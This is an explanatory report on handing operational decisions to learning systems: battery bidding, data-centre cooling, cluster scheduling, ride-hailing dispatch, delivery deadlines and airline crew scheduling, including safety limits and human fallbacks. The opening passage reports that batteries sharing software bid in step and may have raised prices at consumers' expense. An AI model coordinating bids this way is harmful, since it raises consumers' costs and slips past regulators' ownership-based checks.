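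Matching bids alone would not have been enough evidence, because batteries with similar software may simply make similar forecasts. Eschenbaum compared the real groups with 500 sets of matched groups of batteries that used different software, and none of those sets explained the bids as well as the real groups did. The pattern was strongest in bids submitted within 15 minutes of dispatch, when price forecasts are accurate, so poor forecasts are an unlikely explanation.

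The estimated cost to consumers is $5.5 million a year. This estimate assumes all other bids stay the same, although rivals would probably change theirs if these batteries began to compete. The market data can't show how the software came to bid this way. Someone may have designed it to consider all its customers' profits, or the behaviour may have emerged from a shared method, so the bidding isn't direct evidence that independent learning programs collude.

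More public information had mixed effects. In July 2025, the market began publishing the total charge of each region's batteries every five minutes. Batteries then responded better to shortages and surpluses, but bids from batteries using the same software also moved together more closely.

When a battery held back power, 83% of the resulting benefit to other batteries with the same software went to batteries that belonged to a different owner. A standard competition analysis would count these owners as independent rivals, so a regulator that looked only at ownership would miss the problem.

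## What happened when cooling plants and computer clusters were automated?

A cooling plant is easier to hand over to software than bidding in an electricity market. One company usually owns the plant, pays for its power and bears most of the cost if it fails. The plant also had an automatic controller before machine learning was added, and operators can switch back to that controller. In live tests, learned controllers have cut the energy use of the equipment they control by 9% to 21%, but keeping temperatures within limits has been harder than saving energy.

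### From advice to control at Google

In 2016, Google began using neural networks to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres. Operators reviewed each recommendation and made the change themselves. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a 40% cut in the cooling bill. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that other researchers later criticised that claim because it had not been peer reviewed and nobody could reproduce it.

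Operators learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, write that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked for a system that could make the changes itself. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the software was running the cooling at several data centres by August 2018.

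This moved Google from a system that recommended settings to one that applied them itself, subject to checks. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different settings would affect energy use. It rejects settings whose predictions are too uncertain or that break the operators' limits, then sends the best of the rest to the data centre. A local control system checks these against its own limits before applying them. If the plant still breaks a limit, it automatically goes into a neutral state. Operators can return to the conventional rules at any time.

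Gamble and Gao report that savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They measured savings against the plants' past performance, so other changes at the sites may explain part of the improvement. Google had also given up some savings for safety by restricting the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used. The earlier 40% figure comes from a different system and period, so we can't tell from the two figures whether removing people from the process raised or lowered the savings.

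Researchers disagree about whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning. Rawat leaves it out of the confirmed cases because no public primary source rules out predictive control, in which a model forecasts the result of each possible action and a program picks the action with the best forecast. Gamble and Gao's description would fit predictive control, but a later team from DeepMind, Google and the cooling company Trane used a similar algorithm and called it reinforcement learning. The difference matters for safety if a system tries uncertain actions on real equipment to learn from them. Trane's controller did this occasionally, but Gamble and Gao don't mention any such experiments.

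### Choosing settings every five minutes

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the Trane system, a learned controller that ran the chiller plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Such a plant cools water for air conditioning and releases the heat outdoors. Trane's existing controller used hand-written rules to switch equipment on and off and to set target temperatures and flow rates. The learned controller chose those targets instead, and the equipment still used its own controls to reach them.

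Every five minutes, the system went through six steps:

1. It read 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were running.
2. It generated possible actions. Each action had 12 parts, including a target temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps to run. Even a coarse search would have produced about 10 million combinations, but 59 limits on the actions reduced them to about 100,000.
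3. Ten neural networks predicted how much energy each action would use over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted the highest or lowest value of each sensor reading that had a limit, and there were 24 such limits.
4. The program discarded every action that it predicted would break one of the 24 limits.
5. It usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a margin for uncertainty.
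6. The building's management system ran its own safety checks and could change the action before it reached the equipment.

An action limit applies to the command itself. If a chiller's target temperature may be at most 42°F, a program can enforce the limit by comparing two numbers. A predicted limit applies to what happens next, such as keeping the water at or below 45°F for the next 15 minutes. The program can only estimate whether an action will meet this limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds the same difference on power grids, where restricting a policy's actions is easy but keeping the resulting voltages and line flows safe is difficult.

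To allow for errors, Trane's controller measured how much its ten networks disagreed. For an upper limit, it kept an action only if

predicted value + α × uncertainty ≤ limit

where the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the ten predictions and α was set to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the water may not exceed 7.0°C. If the networks predict a peak of 6.8°C with an uncertainty of 0.3, the sum is 7.1 and the program discards the action. An action with a predicted peak of 6.9°C and an uncertainty of 0.05 passes, because the sum is only 6.95.

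This margin is modest. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3°C, an action with a predicted peak of 6.7°C would just pass but exceed the limit about 16% of the time. All ten networks could also be wrong in the same way, so the building's independent checks mattered.

The old controller took over if no acceptable action remained or if a reading went past its limit by more than a set tolerance. Trane and the researchers could switch off the learned controller whenever they were uncomfortable with its choices. After a shutdown, someone at Trane had to turn it back on by hand.

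### Learning what the controls do

Early versions of the networks had a serious fault that ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal. They learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather and to ignore the control settings, because the old controller had kept many of those settings the same throughout the historical data. The networks therefore forecast energy use well but were useless for choosing settings.

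Luo and colleagues found the fault by testing the networks on a few dozen relationships that engineers already understood. For example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one when a building needs little cooling, but the early networks predicted no difference. They fixed this by choosing the networks' inputs more carefully and by training only on data from periods when the learned controller was in charge, even though they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

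The learned controller's data was more varied partly because of deliberate exploration. In 5% of its decisions, it favoured actions that looked promising but had uncertain results. These actions still had to satisfy every limit, including the uncertainty margin.

Luo and colleagues also wrote rules for how many chillers to run instead of leaving that important decision to the networks, which chose the other settings. A chiller couldn't switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off was safe only if the others could meet demand for that long. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

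Learning from experience also had a less obvious risk. A chiller's sensor sometimes read 2°F higher than the main sensor, which was used to enforce the 45°F limit. The controller learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which produced water at the permitted 45°F and saved energy. If a technician had then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting could have produced water 2°F too warm until the controller adjusted. Recalibrations did cause sudden jumps in the plant's data.

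### The two live tests

Luo and colleagues ran a switchback experiment at each site for about three months, alternating daily between the old and learned controllers. They excluded the first two hours after each change and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% at the other.

This is stronger evidence than Google's comparison with past performance, because both controllers ran in the same season on the same equipment. Engineers had also tuned the old controller before the tests, so the learned one was compared with an improved version of it. The savings are large for this field, where carefully measured improvements over established methods are typically 1% or 2%, according to Rawat.

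The savings were smaller in hot weather and when demand was high. A controller has few choices when equipment is running near its maximum, so savings in a hot summer might be smaller than in the tests. The controller's results improved during the tests, but the researchers were also fixing its software and the weather was getting cooler, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from learning.

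The controller met the 24 predicted limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. The building managers allowed small breaches, and the usual approach would have been to penalise each one. However, Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. They also found it impossible to guarantee that future readings would stay within hard limits, so they designed the system to guarantee only that the plant would respect the limits if the predictions were correct.

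Even listing the limits was difficult, because managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable but had never needed to describe every unacceptable situation mathematically. Some of the first limits contradicted one another and left the controller with no permitted action. Others were so strict that the old controller broke them too. During the trial, with the learned controller already running, the engineers worked with Trane to loosen these limits, sometimes after noticing that the old controller had taken a sensible action that the new one was forbidden to take.

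### Later cooling systems

Meta trained a cooling policy in a simulator of its data centres rather than experimenting on a live plant. In one pilot region, the policy cut supply-fan energy use by an average of 20% and water use by 4%, according to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024).

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on records from a commercial data centre in China, without a simulator or live trial and error. They then let it run the air-cooling units in two server rooms for a total of 2,000 hours during 2024. The data centre's operator first let them control 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them. The cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy for each kilowatt-hour the servers used, and the air never exceeded its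 temperature limit.

The policy saved energy mainly by slowing the fans and opening the cold-water valves slightly further. A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed use a quarter as much power as one at full speed. A conventional controller that adjusts each unit separately can't divide the work this way.

The cooling units had used only about 4% to 6% as much energy as the servers, so the policy saved energy equal to roughly 1% of the servers' consumption. The measure also leaves out the plant that chills the water, which may have worked slightly harder because the valves were further open. The comparison was also weaker than Luo and colleagues'. In the longest test, the learned policy ran for 14 days and the conventional controller for the next 14, so conditions may have differed.

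Zhan and colleagues penalised high temperatures in the training reward, the approach that Luo and colleagues had found so difficult. Zhan's team recorded no violations in 2,000 hours, which is encouraging, but that is less than three months and may not include a rare equipment failure. They also tested several methods on a small system with 22 servers and a stricter temperature limit. Two of the other learned methods saved energy but let the air get too warm, so a good safety record for one learned controller is weak evidence that another will be safe.

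Operators of newer data centres may have less time to correct mistakes. When a large AI job starts, thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. A conventional controller for liquid cooling responds only after the coolant warms up, which causes a delay of three to five minutes. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells learned controllers, reports that its software monitors the chips' power use and responds in under ten seconds. In live tests, it reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers. A conventional controller could also use the power readings, so the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from learning. Phaidra and the cloud company CoreWeave are now extending the system across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled machines.

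Much of the other evidence is further from practice. Tomorrow's World Today's *New AI Software Could Cut Data Center Cooling Costs By 25%* describes results from a simulated facility in Houston. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers who build accurate forecasting models rarely measure how much energy those forecasts save. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* notes that research on data-centre cooling lacks classical gradient-based optimisation methods. So when machine learning beats hand-written rules, that doesn't show a plant needs it, because a conventional optimiser might have beaten them too.

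### A scheduling rule for Google's clusters

Google also used machine learning to improve Borg, the software that assigns jobs to its computers. A computer that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if most of its processors are idle. Placing jobs more carefully can reduce this wasted capacity. Deciding where a job runs is separate from deciding whether to delay it to cut emissions.

Google DeepMind gave its AlphaEvolve system the scoring rule that Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, was already using. Language models proposed changes to the code, and a simulator scored each new version on past records of Google's jobs and machines. The best versions became starting points for further changes. Engineers then tested the resulting rule on recent records that the search hadn't used, and it beat the existing one. Google introduced the new rule across all its clusters, where measurements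 confirmed the simulator's results. It recovered an average of 0.7% of the whole company's computing capacity.

The rule is only a few lines long. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, though it also considers other objectives. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to 2 when c and m are equal and grow as they move apart, so the rule avoids using up one resource while leaving the other idle.

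Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. One machine has 4 cores and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 20 cores and 10 GB free, so c is 0.1, m is 0.8 and the score is about −9. The rule assigns the job to the first machine, which will still have room for another job of the same size. The second machine would have had 18 free cores left but only 2 GB of memory.

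Google DeepMind chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning because the rule performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy.

### Reviewing a rule once

Because Borg's rule doesn't change, engineers only have to read it once, and they may find problems that a test would miss. For example, the rule would divide by zero if a job requested no memory. An engineer who notices this can check whether Borg ever receives such a job and add a safeguard if necessary.

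Nobody could review Trane's ten neural networks this way, and because the system retrained them every day, any approval would have applied for only one day. Luo and colleagues instead used automated tests of the known relationships to decide whether to deploy a new model, and they applied limits and fallbacks to every action. Anyone who trusts a model at every step therefore depends on those checks for as long as it runs.

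Borg's rule is safe partly because its code is readable and partly because Borg first removes machines that are unavailable or can't run the job, so the rule scores only the rest. A neural network in place of the rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't assign a job to a machine without enough free memory. In a cooling plant, whether an action is safe depends on what the temperature does afterwards, and readable code can get that wrong as well. Trane's old controller used only hand-written rules, and it broke some of the predicted limits too.

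A fixed rule can also become outdated. If Google's jobs began to need much more memory, the rule might waste more capacity than a new one would, and engineers would have to notice the extra waste and run the search again. A model that retrains every day may adapt sooner, but its behaviour can change without anyone deciding to change it.

Cooling engineers can't always use Google's approach to Borg. AlphaEvolve needs an automatic way to score each version of the code, and Google DeepMind says tasks that require manual experiments are outside the system's scope. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their chiller plants, and a fair comparison of two controllers on the real equipment took months. Judging by Meta's simulator, a similar search might work for some data centres, but Zhan and colleagues consider accurate simulators of server rooms exceptionally hard to build.

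## What happened when ride-hailing dispatch was handed to a learning system?

Lyft and DiDi handed only part of the dispatch decision to a learning system. It estimates the value of each possible match, and a conventional algorithm still chooses among them. In live tests, fewer Lyft riders were left without a car, and DiDi drivers' total income rose slightly. The tests provide little evidence of how the gains were divided among drivers, which is the subject of much of the dispute over automated dispatch.

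### Matching in batches

The obvious way to dispatch, sending each rider the nearest free driver as soon as the request arrives, can make pickups take longer overall. Azagirre and colleagues give an example. At 6:00 a rider requests a car. Driver A is three minutes away and driver B is two, so B gets the trip. At 6:01 a second rider requests one, five minutes from B but ten from A. Only A is still free, so the two pickups take 2 + 10 = 12 minutes. If the program had waited for the second request, it could have sent A to the first rider and B to the second, for a total of 3 + 5 = 8 minutes.

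In batch matching, which Lyft uses, the program waits a few seconds and matches all the requests together. A longer wait gives the program more combinations to choose from, but riders also wait longer to learn who is coming, and some may give up.

In mathematical terms, each batch is an assignment problem. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if rider i gets driver j and 0 if not, and let wᵢⱼ be the weight of that match. The program maximises

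Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ

subject to the limits of one driver per rider (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every i) and one rider per driver (Σᵢ aᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every j).

The Hungarian method finds the best assignment for any set of weights, so a company can change what it wants from a match without changing the algorithm. But if the weights reflect only pickup time, the assignment does not account for where each trip will leave the driver.

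### What a driver's position is worth

The learned component estimates V(s), how much a driver in situation s (such as a particular place and time) can expect to earn over the next few hours. In Lyft's example, two drivers log on in Oakland at 7 a.m. One earns $300 before logging off and the other earns $150, so the value of being in Oakland at 7 a.m. is their average, $225.

The weight of a match is the fare plus the change in the value of the driver's position. Leaving out cancellations and a small discount for later earnings, it is

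w = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the fare and s′ is the driver's situation after the trip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $45 trip from Oakland ends in central San Francisco, where the driver's position will be worth $210. The weight is 45 + 210 − 225 = $30. Another $45 trip ends in a quiet suburb, where the position will be worth $190, so its weight is only $10. If one driver is free, the rider going to San Francisco gets the car.

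The program uses the same calculation to learn. After matching a driver, it changes its estimate for the starting point:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

α is the learning rate, which sets how much one trip changes the estimate. If α is 0.1, the San Francisco trip raises Oakland's value from $225 to $228. When a driver waits without a trip, the value falls slightly every few seconds. The estimates therefore change with market conditions. In Miami, they rose on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to the previous week's level several days later.

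These weights favour riders whose trips leave drivers in busy places. Someone going home to a quiet suburb may wait longer when cars are scarce, but neither Lyft nor DiDi reported its test results by destination.

Lyft's program calculates the values by adding up table entries for features such as the area, the time and the type of vehicle. Lyft decided against a deep neural network because it wasn't transparent enough for such a critical part of the business. DiDi had used a neural network in an earlier version. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes its replacement, a table with one value per location, which is easier to run at DiDi's scale. The new version matches drivers every two seconds and updates the table every ten. It also gives less weight to matches that the driver or rider is likely to cancel.

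Even when the table is readable, a particular match is hard to explain because the driver a rider gets depends on all the other weights in the batch.

### Testing a whole city at once

In an ordinary A/B test, a company gives the new method to a random half of its users and compares the two halves. This can mislead in ride-hailing because both halves share the same drivers. Suppose each half makes 100 requests and there are enough drivers for 160 trips. Under the old method, each half gets 80 trips. If the new method raises its half to 90 trips, the other half gets only 70. The test then shows a gain of 20 trips, even though the total is still 160.

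The test can also understate the improvement, because if the new method moves drivers to places where riders will soon need them, riders in the other half benefit too.

Lyft therefore ran a switchback experiment, so that everyone in a region had the same dispatch method at any given time. In a simplified version of its design, a random draw picks the method for one period, and the other method runs in the next. A week later, every period gets the opposite method, so both methods cover the same hours of the week.

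The length of the periods matters because a new method can't reposition drivers immediately. It can send a driver downtown only when a rider wants to go there. Lyft found that most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so it needed periods of more than four hours, and it discarded the data from around each switch. Longer periods meant fewer comparisons per week, and the experiment took a month across all its regions.

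The share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%. This is a relative change, so if 10% of requests had previously failed, 8.7% would fail under the new method. Riders cancelled 3% less often, and the share of rides with five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated from its internal models that the new method would add more than $30 million a year in revenue.

DiDi alternated between its learned dispatch method and its standard one every three hours for two weeks in five cities. The table orders the cities by how many matching calls each contributed.

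| City | Matching calls | Change in driver income | Change in completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 6.08 million | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| I | 4.46 million | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| IV | 1.04 million | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V | 0.47 million | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| VI | 0.19 million | +0.15% | −1.10% |
| Weighted average | | +1.34% | +0.42% |

Two large cities accounted for 86% of the calls, so the average mostly reflects their results rather than those of the smaller cities. If every city counted equally, the income gain would be about 0.6%. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that the standard method already works well in small cities, where drivers and riders are few and far apart. The published results have no margins of error, so the small losses may be due to chance.

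DiDi then introduced the method across one large city. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues compared that city with 36 others and estimated a gain of 5.3% on an undisclosed mix of performance measures. They say that tests that alternate between the old and new methods usually understate long-term effects. Lyft's experience supports this, because its markets took almost as long to settle as a three-hour test period lasts. But seasonal changes may also explain part of the larger figure.

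Neither company's results show whether a typical driver was better off. Lyft's measured results don't include driver pay, although its weights are meant to maximise drivers' long-term earnings. DiDi reported total income, which can rise while many drivers earn less. If ten drivers each earn $100, and a new method raises five of them to $120 and lowers the rest to $90, total income rises by 5%. A switchback experiment is also poorly suited to finding losses that build up over months, because the same drivers work under both methods.

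### Sharing trips among drivers

Drivers who work equally hard can earn very different incomes. In *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, Bokányi and Hannák (2019) simulated identical drivers who each worked a 40-hour week in a city where passengers always got the nearest car. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. With 25 cars per square kilometre, the coefficient was 0.45 when demand was low and 0.01 when demand was high. Inequality therefore depended heavily on how many drivers were competing for trips, which a platform influences when it recruits.

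The researchers then changed the matching rule to include each driver's earnings so far as well as the distance to the rider. Incomes became more equal in every city layout they tested. Where most trips led out of the centre, average income also rose, because the nearest-car rule had left drivers stranded on the outskirts. The simulation used a simple street grid without surge pricing, and real platforms use more complex matching rules.

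Chance differences like these would even out if the simulation ran for long enough. Bokányi and Hannák argue that this does little to help a driver with weekly bills, who may work unsafe hours after a bad week.

A company can add fairness to batch matching without replacing the solver. *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) proposes adding a bonus to the match weight of drivers whose past income is below average. For example, if two drivers' weights for a trip are 30 and 27, a bonus of 5 for the second driver would give them the trip. Someone still has to choose the size of the bonus. *LLM-ODDR* (2025), a dispatch method that uses a language model, also favours drivers who have earned less.

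They also have to choose whether to compare total or hourly income. Suppose one driver has earned $80 in four hours and another has earned $150 in ten. A rule that equalises total income favours the first driver, who chose to work less, while one that equalises hourly income favours the second, who earned $15 an hour compared with the first driver's $20.

Researchers disagree about whether treating drivers more fairly makes the service worse. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, describes a study using data on 1,462 drivers in an Asian city that tried to equalise income per hour of active time. Incomes became more equal and customers waited less, because drivers happened to end up in better places for later requests. Xu and Xu (2020), in *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare*, treat fairness and profit as conflicting goals. In their model, drivers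 earn unequal amounts because riders cancel more often on drivers from some demographic groups, so giving those drivers more trips can mean more cancellations. A fairer rule can equalise incomes without making the service worse when the inequality comes from badly placed cars, but this is less likely when it comes from riders' prejudice.

### Uber's pay and Lyft's guarantee

A driver's income also depends on how the platform sets and divides fares, a separate decision from matching. In 2023, Uber introduced dynamic pricing in the UK, under which an algorithm sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, who had used data-protection law to obtain their records from Uber.

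Average pay before costs such as fuel, adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. The hours include all the time a driver was available for work. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change.

Uber counts only the time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. On that measure, hourly pay fell by 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91, compared with 14% when waiting is included. Most of the fall therefore came from longer waits between trips. Dynamic pricing might have caused some of the extra waiting, but so might weaker demand, a different way of assigning trips or an influx of new drivers, which some drivers blamed. Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay. Their volunteers may also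 have had more problems with Uber than other drivers had. The study is good evidence that these drivers' pay got worse, but it doesn't show that the matching algorithm was responsible.

Uber called some of the claims "totally false" and said that all drivers see their potential earnings before accepting a trip, according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. But drivers still don't know how long they will wait for the next trip.

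Uber had said that its share of fares was stable, and Binns and colleagues found that its average share was still 25%, but the median had risen to 29%. The two figures differ because Uber took more on many trips and less on others, sometimes making a loss. If it took 30%, 29% and 16% on three trips, for example, the mean would be 25% and the median 29%. It also took a larger share of higher fares.

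Outsiders can rarely check such claims. Chicago publishes data on ride-hailing trips, but researchers can't tell which trips belong to the same driver, so they can't calculate anyone's daily earnings, according to *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025).

Lyft's experience shows that a platform can also use pay rules to help drivers. In February 2024, it began guaranteeing drivers at least 70% of what riders paid each week, after external fees, and showing them how it divided each fare. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) compared drivers in the Los Angeles area, where the policy started, with drivers in neighbouring markets that got it three months later. Weekly hours rose by between 8.6% and 33.3%, depending on the estimation method. Drivers also earned more per hour, and the effects were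 strongest for those who had earned less before. However, drivers concentrated more on busy areas, so the supply of cars became slightly less equal across the region. Lyft supplied the data but did not fund the study.

### Delivery deadlines in China

Food-delivery platforms also set a time limit for each order. In China, a platform could shorten its limits when its system detected that past journeys had been faster, and couriers could lose income even for small delays, according to Cooperativa's *China entrega nuevas normas a repartidores y reordena el trabajo en plataformas* (2026).

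Together, these rules can create a feedback loop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform allows 30 minutes for a route and fines anyone who is late. Couriers run red lights to avoid fines and take 26 minutes on average. The system learns that the route takes 26 minutes and cuts the limit to 28, so couriers have to take more risks. If checked, the system's forecasts would be accurate, because couriers change their behaviour to meet the limits.

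Meituan, one of China's main delivery platforms, stopped fining its dedicated couriers in 2022 and began a trial for its crowdsourced couriers in December 2024. By November 2026, both Meituan and its rival Taobao Flash Shopping had ended fines for late delivery, according to City News Service's *Delivery Fines End at Meituan and Taobao, but Points Still Pressure Riders*.

Authorities had meanwhile increased pressure on platforms. In March 2026, China's trade union federation, its labour ministry and two business associations issued guidelines for negotiating over platforms' work rules and algorithms (赵, 2026, *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*). Cooperativa describes further government and Communist Party rules that require platforms to review delivery times and order allocation, and to log workers off automatically after a certain number of hours. Workers also gained a right to know and help shape the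 rules that determine their rates, routes and ratings. By 10 November, 18 large platform companies had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers. DiDi's agreement refers to the local hourly minimum wage.

Meituan says it now adds time for red lights, based on the average stop at each junction. According to 云飞 (2026), in *美团推进算法治理优化*, the company prompts couriers to rest after eight hours and logs them off after twelve. Only time with an order counts toward these limits, so a courier's whole day can be longer than twelve hours.

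Ending the fines seems to have harmed customers little. In some pilot cities, the rate of late orders rose by only about 0.8% and complaints fell by 12%, according to 中国宁波网's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026). One courier said that red lights no longer made him panic, while a customer worried about delays in rainstorms and the evening rush. The figures don't include accidents, so they can't show whether couriers are safer.

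Couriers who are late now lose points instead of money. Those on Taobao told reporters that a low score brings them longer and less desirable trips, and Meituan's couriers may have to take training or stop accepting orders for a time. This moves part of the penalty from the courier's pay into the dispatch system, where it may be harder to challenge because couriers can see a fine on a statement but not the better orders that went to someone else.

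Taobao replied that couriers with high scores earn extra rewards, and that it keeps deliveries efficient by combining orders along the same route. The trade union federation plans to monitor the agreements and extend them to the platforms' local branches and labour contractors. Pan Helin, an economist quoted by 赵, said that platforms had not fully carried out some earlier reforms and that supervision had been inadequate.

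## How are airline crews scheduled, and who has the final say?

Large airlines build their crew schedules with solvers, and the law and union agreements limit how long crews can be on duty. So far, machine learning has mostly made the solvers faster. People still decide which schedule to publish. They also decide how to recover when a storm disrupts it, which is much harder to delegate than planning.

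### Pairings first, then people

An airline first builds its pairings, which are round trips from a crew's base, and then assigns them to individual pilots and flight attendants.

A pairing is legal only if it satisfies both the safety rules and the union agreement. Typical rules set a minimum rest between working days and limit the number of flights per day and days per pairing. Air France's collective agreements run to hundreds of pages, according to *Aircraft routing and crew pairing* (2017).

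Let cⱼ be the cost of pairing j, and let xⱼ be 1 if the airline uses that pairing and 0 if not. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the pairing includes flight i and 0 if not. The solver minimises

Σⱼ cⱼ xⱼ

subject to

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ = 1 for every flight i

so the chosen pairings cover each flight exactly once. Mathematicians call this a set-partitioning model because the pairings divide the flights into groups that don't overlap.

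The model is short, but nobody can list all the possible pairings for a large airline. If a crew could continue on any of 20 flights after each landing, one first flight could lead to 20⁷, or about 1.3 billion, sequences of eight flights. Many would be illegal, but there would still be far too many legal ones to list.

Solvers therefore start with a small set of pairings and generate more as needed, a method called column generation. In an invented example, an airline flies from its base to Lyon and back in the morning, and to Nice and back in the afternoon. The first plan uses one crew for each round trip, at $500 per crew. The solver uses this plan to calculate a price for covering each flight, say $250. It then looks for a legal pairing that costs less than the combined prices of its flights. One crew could fly all four flights for $850, which is less than their combined price of $1,000,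 so the solver adds that pairing and solves the problem again.

When no such pairing remains, the solver has found the best answer to an easier problem that allows fractions of a pairing. A further search turns this answer into a plan that crews can fly.

### Where learning helps

A solver works faster if it starts from a good guess. In *Flight-connection prediction for airline crew scheduling to construct initial clusters*, Yaakoubi, Soumis and Lacoste-Julien (2019) trained a neural network on 300,000 connections from an airline's past schedules. The network predicts a crew's next flight from the one the crew has just finished. It was right 99.7% of the time overall and 82.5% on harder cases.

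The network had no information about the airline's rules or costs. It only predicted which flights probably belonged together, so that the solver could treat each group as a unit and split it later if necessary. On a week with 10,000 flights, this made the solver ten times as fast and the plan up to 0.2% cheaper.

In *Structured Convolutional Kernel Networks for Airline Crew Scheduling* (Yaakoubi, Soumis and Lacoste-Julien, 2021), the same three researchers later moved to a month with 50,000 flights and trained a different network to propose a complete starting plan. The network mispredicted only 0.28% of connections, but 11% of the pairings in its plan were illegal, partly because one bad connection can make a whole pairing illegal. The researchers broke up these pairings before the solver ran. In the standard starting plan, 51% of pairings were illegal.

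The table compares the solver's final plans. The penalties are for dividing work unfairly between crew bases. A deadhead is a flight a crew member takes as a passenger to get into position.

| Starting plan | Total cost | Penalties within that cost | Deadheads | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $20.64 million | $2.13 million | 992 | 46 hours |
| Learned | $18.68 million | $0.42 million | 915 | 64 hours |
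| Result of the learned run, solved again | $17.15 million | $0.06 million | 583 | 41 hours more |

The total cost fell by 9.5% after one run and 17% after two. Most of the first saving came from lower penalties. Excluding penalties, the cost fell by 1.4% and 7.7%. The standard plan didn't get a second run, so some of the later gain may have come from the extra computing time. The results cover only one test month.

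Machine learning can also guide the solver's search. Pereira and colleagues trained a model to imitate the choices of a slow but expert method and cut computing time by about 74%, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2025).

For the second stage, Racette and colleagues used a neural network with only 77 adjustable weights to score each possible assignment of a pilot to a pairing or a day off. A program used the scores to fill in the month's roster day by day. These rosters weren't good enough to use in practice, so a solver improved them ten days at a time while keeping the rest of the month fixed. The learned roster helped by providing a reasonable estimate of what each pilot would be doing later in the month. Without it, the solver might have used up flight hours or days off that were needed then.

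In tests on monthly schedules of 5,743 and 7,765 flights, with varying numbers of pilots, the method was more than ten times as fast as a leading commercial solver and lost less than 1% of the pilots' total satisfaction on average. The flight data was based on a real airline's, but the researchers had to invent the pilots' preferences.

In all these methods a conventional solver produces the final schedule, so a bad prediction can make the schedule slower or more expensive to produce, but the solver still runs its legal checks. It is less clear how many airlines use them. *HeuriGym* describes machine-learned pairing generation as integral to commercial products from Jeppesen and Sabre, but it cites only the companies themselves.

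### Rest limits and fatigue scores

Solvers usually treat limits on duty and rest as hard constraints, which means they can't choose a schedule that breaks one, however much money it would save. The program in Racette and colleagues' tests counts flight hours, days off and consecutive working days as it builds a pilot's schedule. It drops any schedule that would exceed 85 flight hours in the month or six working days in a row, or that would leave fewer than ten days off. It also requires at least 12 hours' rest between pairings.

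The program can technically take away days off that the airline has already promised, but the penalty is a million points for each one, compared with 100 for leaving a flight without a pilot. Leaving all 7,765 flights in the larger test uncovered would therefore incur a smaller penalty than breaking one promise. Meeting an ordinary preference, such as a favourite flight, only adds to the satisfaction score.

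A cap on hours can't tell how tired someone will be. As *Validating and Extending the Three Process Model of Alertness in Airline Operations* explains, sleepiness depends mainly on the time of day by the body's clock, how long a person has been awake and how much they slept beforehand. Fatigue models turn these into a score. One widely known model adds two numbers:

alertness = S + C

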